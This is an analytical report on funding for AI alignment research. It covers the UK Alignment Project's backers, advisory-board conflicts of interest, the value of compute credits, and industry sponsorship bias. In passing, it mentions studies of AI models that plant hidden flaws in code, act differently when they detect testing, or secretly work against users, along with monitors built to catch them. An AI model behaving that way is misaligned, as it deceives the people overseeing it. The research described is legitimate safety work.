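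A third argument is that neglected subjects need someone to speak up for them. Agencies tend to hear most from large, established fields, whose members already sit on their panels. Few alignment researchers did in 2022. One commenter on the advocates' announcement cited an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 was $10 million to $50 million, so $20 million from a single program was a big change. The advocates called Open Philanthropy's support "essential". That is plausible, because an agency is more likely to take a risk on a small field when someone else shares the cost, although the advocates also had an interest in thanking Open Philanthropy.

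This last argument persuades only people who agree that the subject deserved more money. A donor who thought public research neglected astrology could make the same argument. Peer review helps, since reviewers can reject all of a field's proposals if the work is poor, but they cannot easily move the money to another subject once the agency has announced the program.

In the Alignment Project, a government body may instead be steering other backers' money. AISI wrote most of the questions, and the other backers added money to the fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for more projects in a competition whose call had closed months earlier. AISI has not published how much it contributed, so outsiders can't compare its share of the money with its influence. If it paid for a third of the fund, for example, a small group of government researchers set the agenda for twice as much outside money as AISI's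 own. That is less troubling than a private donor steering public funds, because AISI answers to ministers and Parliament. The other backers also joined voluntarily, and most knew what AISI wanted to study.

### The advisory board

The UK government described the Alignment Project as "guided by" an expert advisory board. UK AISI lists seven advisers, who will guide its "direction and research focus":

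- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute
- Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Sydney Levine, a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose place is marked "TBC"
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
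- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research

The list reflects AISI's effort to bring in several disciplines. It also has a theoretical side that suits the agenda, since Goldwasser and Lincoln both praise the search for "provable guarantees of alignment" in their statements on the website.

LawZero, the grant-winning nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI, a system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The AI Security Institute named Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the grant, but its list of advisers mentions only his academic posts.

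The award has a simple explanation that doesn't involve favoritism. AISI's research agenda of May 2025 had named Scientist AI as one of several efforts to make AI honest before the fund existed, and LawZero's proposal would have been a strong candidate with different advisers. But the conflict of interest remains, and an applicant who narrowly lost would reasonably want to know whether one of the winners had a friend among the advisers.

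Kolter was advising the Alignment Project before OpenAI became a backer. When the project launched in July 2025, Transformer described him as a member of OpenAI's board, but the list of advisers doesn't mention his board seat. A board member has to look after the organization's interests, and OpenAI has an interest in which alignment problems other people solve. OpenAI promised that its money would not influence which projects were selected, but that promise doesn't cover advice from one of its board members.

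There is no public evidence that either man used his position improperly. Both are leading researchers, and a board without anyone tied to AI companies, safety nonprofits or likely applicants would have far less expertise. In a field this small, the practical solution is for members to declare their conflicts of interest and stay out of the decisions involved.

AISI's published rule on conflicts of interest is a single sentence, which applies from the first quality review onward. AISI does not appear to have published answers to several basic questions:

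- Did the advisers see any applications, or comment on them?
- Did any of them sit on the assessment panel or the selection board?
- Did Bengio withdraw from discussions that affected LawZero?
- Did Kolter withdraw from any that affected OpenAI?
- How many reviewers declared a conflict, and what happened next?

The advisers may have had no part in selection, in which case AISI could answer most of these questions in a sentence or two. The UK government has been more open about a similar group, the expert panel that advises on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. The government's page for the report includes principles and procedures for the panel.

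Advisers also guide the fund's research focus, so withdrawing from a decision would not solve every problem. For example, an adviser might recommend that the next call prioritize AI systems whose reasoning people can inspect. The adviser's own institute might then apply with such a system, and the adviser would leave the room while the board discussed it. Even if the board was fair, the institute would have had an advantage over applicants who first saw the priorities when AISI published them. To reduce that advantage, AISI could publish who contributed to each priority area and ask contributors to declare whether they expect to apply. The bylines on its LessWrong posts already provide some of this information.

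## What do cloud and model credits add to a grant?

The Alignment Project offered grant winners computing as well as cash, with the computing mostly provided as credits. A computer scientist who wants to catch flaws planted in code would probably need both cloud and model credits.

To train her small model, she would use cloud credits, a balance in her account with a cloud company. She rents a machine with several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. She then copies onto it an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training, and trains the model further on examples of flawed code. The company deducts an hourly charge from her balance until she shuts the machine down, even if her program crashed overnight and the GPUs did nothing.

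The larger model that writes the flawed code could be a closed one, which runs only on its developer's computers. Her program sends it requests and receives text over the internet, and the developer deducts API credits according to the amount of text. She needs no GPUs for this part and can use a stronger model than she could run herself.

### Which experiments each kind allows

| Experiment | Rented GPUs and an open-weight model | Queries to a closed model |
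|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model behaves differently when it notices a test | Yes | Yes, but only from its answers |
| Find the internal signals that it has noticed | Yes | Usually not |
| Train a model to misbehave, then try to correct it | Yes | Only if the developer offers further training |
| Have a weaker model check a stronger one's work | Yes | Yes, with the strongest models on sale |

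The biggest difference between using an open-weight model and using an API is how much a researcher can inspect. With an open-weight model, a researcher can record what happens at each step of the computation, change one step and see how the answer changes. An API usually returns only the answer. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common choice in the papers they studied. They also noted that open weights allow further training, which closed models often do not.

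A result from an open-weight model may not hold for a stronger closed one, and buying more API credits doesn't let a researcher examine the closed model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies outside testers' access by what they can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. A company could give alignment researchers more of all three without donating more computing.

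### What the Alignment Project offered

At the fund's launch in July 2025, John Davies, a managing director at AWS, said the company's credits, worth up to £5 million, would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test the safety of models. Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it had a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". Applicants could also request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, which might suit a team that deliberately trains a model to hide flaws.

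The fund later offered API credits too, but its website doesn't name the companies that supply them. AISI had promised to explain later how it would allocate the AWS credits, but it does not appear to have published the method or how much researchers have used.

Not every project needs cloud or model credits. Of the winners the AI Security Institute described, economists at Yale and MIT are working on a theory of rules and incentives for AI systems, which may require little computing. The Stanford team plans to test a new training method "at meaningful scale", which requires a lot of computing. Dividing £5 million in credits equally among 60 projects would give each about £83,000 and waste much of the total.

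It is unclear whether the fund's totals include the credits, because the Canadian announcements conflict and the British statements are inconclusive. AISI told applicants that the £15 million was available for research proposals, and the UK government listed grants and credits as separate kinds of support, which suggests that the £15 million was money. But AISI said in February 2026 that the £27 million would support computing as well as people. If the totals include all £5 million of credits, the credits made up to a third of the fund at its launch.

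### What £50,000 in credits buys

At $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's figures for its grant, £50,000 in credits is worth about $67,000.

Nvidia's H100 is a common GPU for AI research. AWS charges $5.97 an hour for one when customers reserve and pay in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). At that price, $67,000 buys about 11,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour).

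Hao and colleagues collected 5,889 papers on large, general-purpose models from leading conferences and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and the median surveyed project lasted 123 days. Running four GPUs day and night for that long takes 11,808 GPU-hours, and £50,000 in credits would cover about 117 of the 123 days. The credits would probably be enough for a typical project, since researchers also spend time planning, reading results and writing.

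This is only a rough guide, because the two medians come from different samples and the papers mostly used the A100, an older and slower GPU than the H100. Published figures can also be too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the author's survey answer for 140 papers, and in 46% of these the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some of the extra GPUs may have gone to experiments left out of the final paper, so a sensible budget allows for experiments that fail.

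The AWS machine in this example also comes with eight GPUs, and renting it around the clock would use up the £50,000 in 58 days. A team that needs only four GPUs at a time pays for four idle ones unless it runs two experiments at once.

By the same calculation, the full £5 million would run about 128 H100s for a year. This would be a big addition to most university laboratories, but it wouldn't let them compete with AI companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024.

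### Why a pound of credits is worth less than a pound

Companies usually state gifts of credits at face value, but a researcher with cash can often find a lower price elsewhere. For example, Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) lists the company's contribution to a US pilot program for shared research computing as $20 million in credits for its own cloud.

*Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (GPUPriceBook, 2026) lists an H100 on AWS at about $6.88 an hour without a reservation in June 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published on the website of a company that rents out GPUs, cites a market median of about $3.39. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis) reports that customers who signed one-year contracts in March 2026 paid $2.35.

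| How to rent an H100 | Price per hour | GPU-hours for £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, without a reservation | $6.88 | 9,700 |
| AWS, reserved and prepaid | $5.97 | 11,200 |
| Market median, without a contract | $3.39 | 19,800 |
| One-year contract | $2.35 | 28,500 |

At the median price, the 11,200 GPU-hours from the example would cost about £28,000. For a researcher who can choose any provider, £50,000 in AWS credits therefore replaces only a little over half its face value in cash. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AWS, because large cloud companies also include ordinary processors, memory and support in the price. The cheapest rate requires a one-year commitment, which is too long for many grants.

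AWS doesn't publish its cost per GPU-hour, but it is probably well below $5.97, since other companies rent out the same chip for less than half of AWS's price and presumably still make money. An hour on an idle GPU costs AWS little more than the electricity, but when every GPU has a paying customer, giving an hour away means losing a sale.

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that GPUs available to rent without a long contract had sold out. A researcher with cash might not have found any, so credits with guaranteed capacity could have been worth more than their face value. A researcher whose credits lacked that guarantee could have faced the same shortage. By June, GPUPriceBook was describing H100s as cheaper to rent than ever, so the shortage may not have lasted.

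### Expiry, permission and terms of use

Credits often expire. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that give researchers access to AI models or computing. Four stated how long access lasted, normally 365 days, and the other six did not. The Alignment Project was not in the sample, and AISI does not seem to have published an expiry date for its credits.

A one-year limit on credits would be awkward for a two-year project. If the computer scientist needs four months to hire a researcher and another four to collect examples of flawed code, she has only four months left for training. She might then run experiments just to use up the credits. With cash, she could wait until the data was ready.

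The university may also have to approve the service. Lavinda, a chemist, received a 25-seat AI workspace for a research group. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so Lavinda asked for permission to use the workspace with public scientific information. After 18 days, there was still no decision. This is one case, told by the person affected, but it shows how a company can count an award as given before the team can use it as planned. Seven of the ten programs did not report whether people had used their awards or what resulted.

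AWS credits also tie a team to AWS. If another company offers a better chip or a lower price halfway through the project, the team can't transfer its remaining credits, and moving its data and software may take weeks. With API credits, a safety researcher may need to ask a model for output that the developer's terms of use forbid, and could lose the account without a special agreement. The developer can also retire the model before anyone has repeated the experiment.

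A team can't pay salaries with credits, but it can move cash between staff and computing if the funder agrees. The UK AI Security Institute's cost guidance excludes contributions in kind from the costs a team can claim. For example, if a cloud company gives a laboratory £20,000 of free computing, the laboratory can't charge the fund for it.

Credits do have one practical advantage over this fund's cash. The fund pays in arrears, so a small nonprofit needs enough money in the bank to rent GPUs before the grant reimburses it, but it can use credits without that money.

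### Do academics lack computers or people?

The main argument for credits is that many academics have ideas they can't afford to test. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found in an April 2024 survey that 85% of academic researchers had no budget for cloud computing. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and most were dissatisfied with what their institution provided. For someone in that position, 11,200 GPU-hours could make a new kind of experiment possible.

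Scientists in other fields have similar complaints. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) says commercial cloud computing is often too expensive for leading research and recommends that grants include computing.

The survey's organizers found respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and people short of GPUs may be more likely to answer questions about GPUs. *Resource Democratization*, a larger survey, questioned more than 500 AI researchers, who worried more about talent and data than about access to computing. Academics and company researchers mostly gave similar answers.

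Both surveys could be right. Researchers with four GPUs tend to choose questions they can answer with four GPUs, and may then truthfully report that computing power isn't their main problem. A survey about their current projects would miss the experiments they never considered.

More computing also doesn't reliably produce better research. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, although the link with total computing power was stronger. Well-funded laboratories have other advantages, including reputation, so neither link shows that more computing caused the citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences.

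For most alignment projects, people probably cost more than computing. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey had four contributors. If all four worked on it full time for 123 days, at $150,000 a year each with overhead, they would cost about $200,000. The GPUs would cost about $70,000 at AWS's prepaid price if they ran nonstop. Both estimates are probably high, because few contributors work full time on one paper and few GPUs run nonstop.

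Credits therefore seem most useful alongside a salary. British researchers can already apply for computing alone. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has a route that provides computing but no money, and the UK government's *Cloud access call* gives cloud credits to 20 projects by ballot. A professor with a salaried team could make good use of either, but the independent researcher in Nairobi would still need someone to pay him.

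## Does it matter that AI companies help pay?

AI companies that contribute to the Alignment Project help pay for research that may find fault with their own systems. For example, any AI company could benefit from the computer scientist's tool for catching security flaws that a larger model has planted in code, if it works. But while testing it, she might discover that one backer's model plants flaws far more often than its rivals' models do, which would hurt that company even if the tool helped it.

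Companies provide a large part of the fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total, and OpenAI and AWS together account for about two fifths if that total includes all of AWS's credits. Microsoft's and Anthropic's contributions would increase the companies' share, but neither has a published value.

The problem goes beyond funding because technology companies also control the data that scientists need to study their products, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out. A laboratory can buy a drug and analyze it without the manufacturer's help, but it can't look inside a closed AI model unless the developer agrees.

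The conflict of interest is worse for some projects than others. A company has little reason to want a wrong answer to a question in complexity theory, and it could suffer if it relied on a safety method that doesn't work. It has more to lose when researchers measure how dangerous its current models are, or ask whether anyone should build stronger ones yet.

### Why the companies contribute

OpenAI gave the fullest explanation when it announced its grant, which Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer. OpenAI said that no single organization could make advanced AI safe. In its account, companies like itself would do the alignment research that depends on the newest models and large amounts of computing, while independent researchers would work on theory and on ideas that may not fit any company's plans.

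OpenAI also described outside research as insurance in case today's main alignment methods don't work on more capable systems. It wants some "uncorrelated" research, which wouldn't fail for the same reasons. For example, if training models on human feedback stopped working, a group that had been studying mathematical guarantees might still have something useful to offer.

This explanation is believable because it is partly self-interested, since OpenAI gets a wide range of ideas without hiring the people who have them. OpenAI described outside researchers as a source of new approaches but didn't mention having them check its own models. It also said that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that requires frontier models. That is true, but it is partly the companies' choice, since they decide who gets access.

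The other companies have published less about their reasons. Transformer reported at the launch that Anthropic, like AWS, would provide computing. When the UK government announced Microsoft's support, it quoted an OpenAI executive but nobody from Microsoft. Amazon had explained its support for an earlier program on AI fairness. Prem Natarajan, a vice president at its Alexa AI division, said the spread of AI called for "continued multi-sector investments" in making it trustworthy, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website.

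### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners but no government partner. Together they raised over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund independently at first.

The first round, in April 2024, was by invitation. It funded new ways to test what advanced models can do and what risks they pose, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round was a competition that drew more than 100 proposals, with calls in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named the 11 winners in December 2025. They received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each, compared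 with an average of about $600,000 (£450,000) for the Alignment Project.

The fund has paid for research that could embarrass its backers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used the fund's support to build the Virology Capabilities Test. The test is meant to help assess whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses, so a high score would be bad news for the company that released the model. Another grant recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users.

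However, the fund supports research only on models that companies have already deployed. If SecureBio finds a dangerous ability in such a model, the finding comes too late to influence the decision to release it. The rule may be practical, because outsiders rarely have access to unreleased models, but the four companies behind the fund could have given them that access.

The fund also became less independent when Meridian closed and the Forum took over. The handover happened between the second round's calls and its results. The Forum said the winners had gone through "a rigorous review process", but didn't say who the reviewers were or which organization made the final choice.

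By August 2026, the fund had completed only these two rounds. The second used about half of the original $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects addressing "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. An organization founded by AI companies will therefore have a large say in which problems count as urgent, unless it brings in outsiders to decide.

### Amazon and the NSF

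In 2019, the NSF and Amazon started a program on fairness in AI. Each planned to give up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The total of up to $20 million matched the later budget for SLES, but Amazon was to pay half, compared with a quarter for the private partner in SLES.

The NSF (2019) expected to make six to nine awards in the first year, each worth $750,000 to $1.25 million over up to three years. By its last call, it had reduced the range to between $600,000 and $1 million (NSF, 2021). In 2022 the agency selected 13 projects.

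Amazon had no part in choosing the winners, and the NSF gave it less access to the competition than it later gave Open Philanthropy. Amazon could not observe the reviews or read any proposals. It learned only the number of proposals, the number of organizations that submitted them and the number of proposals in each rating category. The NSF didn't explain these limits in its call, but one possible reason is that a company might profit from an unpublished idea in a way that a foundation would not.

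Amazon could have much more contact with the winners once the NSF had chosen them. It paid its share directly, through its own contract or gift, and could require reports, phone calls and site visits. Award holders had to attend two meetings a year, one of them in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. But under the NSF's rules, Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the award holder agreed, and could not direct it. The NSF also told award holders not to give Amazon any information they didn't intend to share widely.

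Researchers had to publish their results promptly, although they could first take time to file a patent. They also had to give the NSF and Amazon a free license, similar to the Alignment Project's, to any inventions. They had to release their code under a license such as Apache, and normally could not use the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Amazon and its competitors could therefore build the code into their products and keep their changes secret.

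The program drew criticism within weeks. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, a *Nature* article, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2019) argued that companies must not keep their power to "frame research on how their systems impact society". He wanted this research to have public money and peer review, and he wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers. The Intercept (2019) later included the program in a critical account of the technology industry's support for AI ethics.

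In its reply, reported in AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), the NSF emphasized that Amazon would not select projects and that the results would be open to everyone. It also argued that partnerships give university researchers real problems from industry to work on. These are good answers to the charge that Amazon could pick friendly researchers or bury bad results, but they don't address Benkler's point about framing.

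The call gave some grounds for his concern. The NSF wrote that funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A researcher who suspected that employers shouldn't use AI to screen job applicants at all would have struggled to promise that. But the NSF also invited proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, which would be inconvenient for a company that wanted to advertise its product as fair. The call doesn't show whether Amazon proposed either passage.

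Amazon's share is also easy to miss in the public record. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the budgets in the agency's list of awards leave out Amazon's money, so each listed budget is only part of what the project cost.

### What sponsorship does in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects results. Researchers divide a large set of drug trials by who paid for them and compare how often each group favors the sponsor's product. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this is fairly easy because most trial reports name their funders.

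Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others, covering more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 out of 100 independent studies reported this, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The evidence on harmful side effects was too uncertain to show a difference.

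The sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias may come from choices that these checks don't cover, such as comparing a company's drug with a weak dose of a rival's. Conclusions also matched results less often in the sponsored studies.

Some of the difference may have an innocent cause. Companies might mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, and those trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial. The review still concluded that there is an industry bias, and rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

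*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* is more relevant to pooled funds. It reports that results favored the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials paid for by industry alone (92%). The rate was lower but still high when industry shared the cost with other funders, at 85 of 106 trials (80%). The difference fits the idea that partners restrain a sponsor, but the two groups of trials may also have tested different kinds of treatment.

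These findings apply best to alignment projects that resemble a drug trial, such as a test of whether a company's model helps with dangerous virology. The researcher chooses the questions, the version of the model and the score that counts as worrying, and each choice could favor the company. A mathematical proof leaves much less room for bias because other mathematicians can check it. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about sponsorship in basic science than in clinical trials, although its authors don't find the existing evidence reassuring.

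### When company money replaces public money

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied researchers who lost government funding and partly replaced it with private money. They had records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, when federal funding for some narrow fields fell temporarily by at least 40%. They followed about 18,000 people and compared those whose field had such a cut with those whose field never did, allowing for differences between university departments.

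| Outcome for a researcher | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that tend to get some | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled, from a very low level |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80% |

The lost papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, and companies were more likely to own them. More than 40% of the company-owned patents belonged to the company that had funded the researcher, compared with 1.6% if ownership had been random. Babina and colleagues think contracts are the main reason, because companies usually negotiate for rights to the results and federal agencies usually don't.

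The overall fall in publications was no longer statistically significant when the economists allowed for researchers in the same field or department having similar outcomes, but the fall in basic and highly cited papers was. The publications came from PubMed, a database of mostly medical and biological research, so they are a poor guide to computer science. The researchers also lost money overall, which could explain some of the changes even if the source of the money made no difference.

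The Alignment Project differs from this situation because its company money came on top of public money, at least officially, and because researchers keep ownership of what they make. The study is more useful as a warning about what could happen if governments withdrew. Babina and colleagues mention that in 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for computer science research at universities from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were spending more. A British minister looking for savings could make the same argument about AISI's share of the fund.

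*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares AI papers that acknowledge money from large technology companies with those that had public funding or none. The company-funded papers get more citations, but they are more insular and focus more on recent work. The money may not have caused these differences, since companies may choose well-connected researchers. But OpenAI wants its grant to support unfamiliar ideas, so it would be a bad sign if papers funded by the grant mostly cited the companies' recent work.

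Pooling could make this kind of study harder. If a paper's acknowledgements name only the Alignment Project, readers can't tell whether OpenAI, a foundation or the British government paid for the work. AISI could solve this by publishing which backers funded each project.

### Three safeguards

A joint fund can limit a company's influence by letting a public body choose the projects, by taking money from several rival companies, and by guaranteeing that researchers can publish.

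| | AI Safety Fund | NSF and Amazon | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses projects | Meridian at first; unclear for the second round | The NSF | A selection board after AISI's review, though backers may use their own scoring |
| Can companies read proposals? | Not stated | No | Backers may review them; it isn't public which companies did |
| AI companies contributing | Four | One | Four |
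| Publication | Results to appear on the fund's website | Prompt publication required | AISI decides any restrictions case by case |

The Alignment Project documents its selection process fairly well. The AI Security Institute has described its criteria, and says expert reviewers and a "moderation board" assessed the full proposals. OpenAI has promised that its money doesn't influence the process. AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft don't appear to have publicly promised the same. This matters because backers may score applications themselves.

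A public body can also depend on the companies in ways unrelated to grants. AISI needs developers' cooperation to test the leading models. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported in July 2025 that this cooperation was voluntary, and that limited access to the models' weights and training data had held back AISI's tests. This gives AISI a reason not to annoy the companies, though there is no public sign that it has affected a grant. The NSF had less to fear from Amazon because it didn't need access to Amazon's products to do its job.

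Having several companies in the fund helps most when a finding hurts one of them and benefits the others. If the computer scientist shows that one company's model plants more flaws, its competitors would be happy for everyone to know. But the four companies are not fully independent, since Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Amazon has done the same in Anthropic. They also share some interests. None of them would welcome strong evidence that nobody can yet control the most advanced models, because governments might respond by restricting them all.

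Foundations and private donors can balance the companies' influence by paying for work that no company would. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood's money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

But much of the philanthropic money is tied to AI. Stan argues that the next wave of donations depends on AI companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, also have a lot of their wealth in AI. A fund with such donors is less independent of the industry than it looks from a list of its backers, although donors with shares in an AI company can still pay for research that criticizes it, and some clearly do.

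The Alignment Project's rules are least settled on freedom to publish. The NSF and Amazon wrote prompt publication into their call, so applicants knew the rule before they applied. AISI's case-by-case approach may be sensible for research that could help attackers, but its published guidance doesn't rule out a company asking for a delay because a result is embarrassing. The funding agreement could settle this in one sentence, by stating that backers may object to publication only on security grounds and that AISI makes the final decision.

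A rule like that protects researchers from a veto, but they may still soften their own criticism. Babina and colleagues found that, among people with private funding who went on to work for any of about 500 sponsoring companies, 20% joined the one that had paid for their own research. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of its models, whoever pays for the project.

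Researchers may also worry about losing access to a company's models. If the computer scientist publishes her comparison and the company stops supporting the fund, AISI could look for another backer. But if the company refuses to let her study its next model, no other funder can give her access. Benkler's proposal to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers would help, but AISI can't require such sharing through a grant program.

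## Which research did the joint funds support?

SLES mostly supported research on robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. The Alignment Project seems to have funded more work on general-purpose AI models, some of it by economists, statisticians and physicists.

### The first 11 SLES projects

The table counts the 11 projects that the NSF announced in October 2023. Each project appears once, under the kind of system named in its title or short description, or under its main method or problem if no particular system is named.

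| Subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 4 | Princeton; Virginia; Illinois and South Carolina; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Learning systems in unfamiliar conditions | 2 | Wisconsin; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
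| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |

The Michigan team works on distributional reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for good results. It usually aims for the highest average reward, but a high average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one delivery route takes 20 minutes every time, while another takes 15 minutes but ends in a crash once in 1,000 trips. A system trained only to minimize average travel time would choose the second route. In distributional reinforcement learning, the system learns the whole range of possible results, so it can avoid a route with a small chance of a crash.

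The Pennsylvania reinforcement learning project uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. If a drone's camera estimates that a person is 10 meters away, and 95% of its errors in earlier tests were smaller than 1.5 meters, the drone can plan as though the person were only 8.5 meters away. This margin is reliable only if new flights resemble the tests. Fog, for example, could make the errors much larger. The Wisconsin team studies how a system can detect data unlike anything it learned from, which would help identify when the drone's margin is no longer reliable.

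The two projects on generative AI seek similar guarantees. The Harvard project aims to provide mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The UCLA and Illinois team is developing ways to check and enforce safety limits on systems that produce their output step by step, as chatbots do.

The second round probably had a similar emphasis. Of its three awards with public records, one is for testing self-driving vehicles and another for robots that help older people live at home.

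### Why autonomous systems came first

Robotics already had a workable definition of safety. Control engineers traditionally define a set of safe states and try to guarantee that a machine never leaves that set, according to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report on the February 2025 workshop for SLES investigators. One of the report's examples is a four-propeller drone (quadrotor) that must not hit the ceiling.

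Suppose the drone is at height *h* and rising at speed *v*, the ceiling is at height *H*, and the drone can slow down at a rate *a*. It needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it's safe as long as

*h* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *H*.

If the drone is rising at 2 meters per second and can slow by 4 meters per second every second, it needs half a meter to stop. Under a 3-meter ceiling, it has to start braking before it rises above 2.5 meters. A small program can repeat this check many times a second and take over when necessary.

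Machine learning complicates the guarantee. If a neural network estimates the drone's height from camera images, the inequality may hold for the estimate but not for the drone's actual height. This problem is hard even though everyone agrees on what counts as a collision.

Nobody can write a similar inequality for a chatbot. The workshop's participants found no single definition of safety and discussed safety in terms of a system's physical state, its resistance to attackers, and its effects on people. They agreed that the harm depends on the setting. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs help walking.

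Most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly) or the study of computer-controlled physical systems, so the workshop's organizers invited specialists in language models and learning theory. One of the workshop's four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, a subject SLES had excluded from its grants.

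Alur and colleagues also argue that industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so government should fund the research. This argument is more convincing for general theory than for self-driving cars, whose makers lose a great deal if their cars crash.

### Twelve Alignment Project grants

The next table covers 12 of the 60 first-round projects, sorted by the field that supplies their main method, so a physicist's technique for training AI counts as physics. Eight are the projects described by AISI, CIFAR and the ELLIS Institute. Two come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and one from the Toulouse School of Economics announcement *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). The last, by Arcadia Impact, is probably one of the 60, since a paper led by Arcadia researchers acknowledges the Alignment Project.

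| Field | Project leaders | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and mathematics | Ben Van Roy, Stanford | How can training produce a dangerously misaligned system? |
| Statistics and mathematics | John Duchi, Stanford | What data do AI systems need to reflect people's honest preferences? |
| Statistics and mathematics | Linglong Kong, Alberta | Can training correct a model's bad behavior while people are using it? |
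| Statistics and mathematics | Bei Jiang, Alberta | How often do models fail in ways that ordinary tests miss? |
| Economics and game theory | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Which rules would make an AI system with unknown aims and abilities act as people want? |
| Economics and game theory | Alex Smolin, Toulouse, and Piotr Dworczak, Northwestern | How should people deal with AI systems that may be misaligned? |
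| Economics and game theory | Zhijing Jin, Toronto | What safety guarantees are possible when AI agents work together? |
| Computer science | LawZero | Can an AI system give reliable answers without having goals of its own? |
| Computer science | ELLIS Institute | Can models tell when someone is testing them? |
| Computer science | Arcadia Impact | Can documents about good behavior change what a model learns later? |
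| Physics | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Can developers predict which of many possible models training will produce? |
| Physics | Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | What can simulated particle physics reveal about how AI models learn? |

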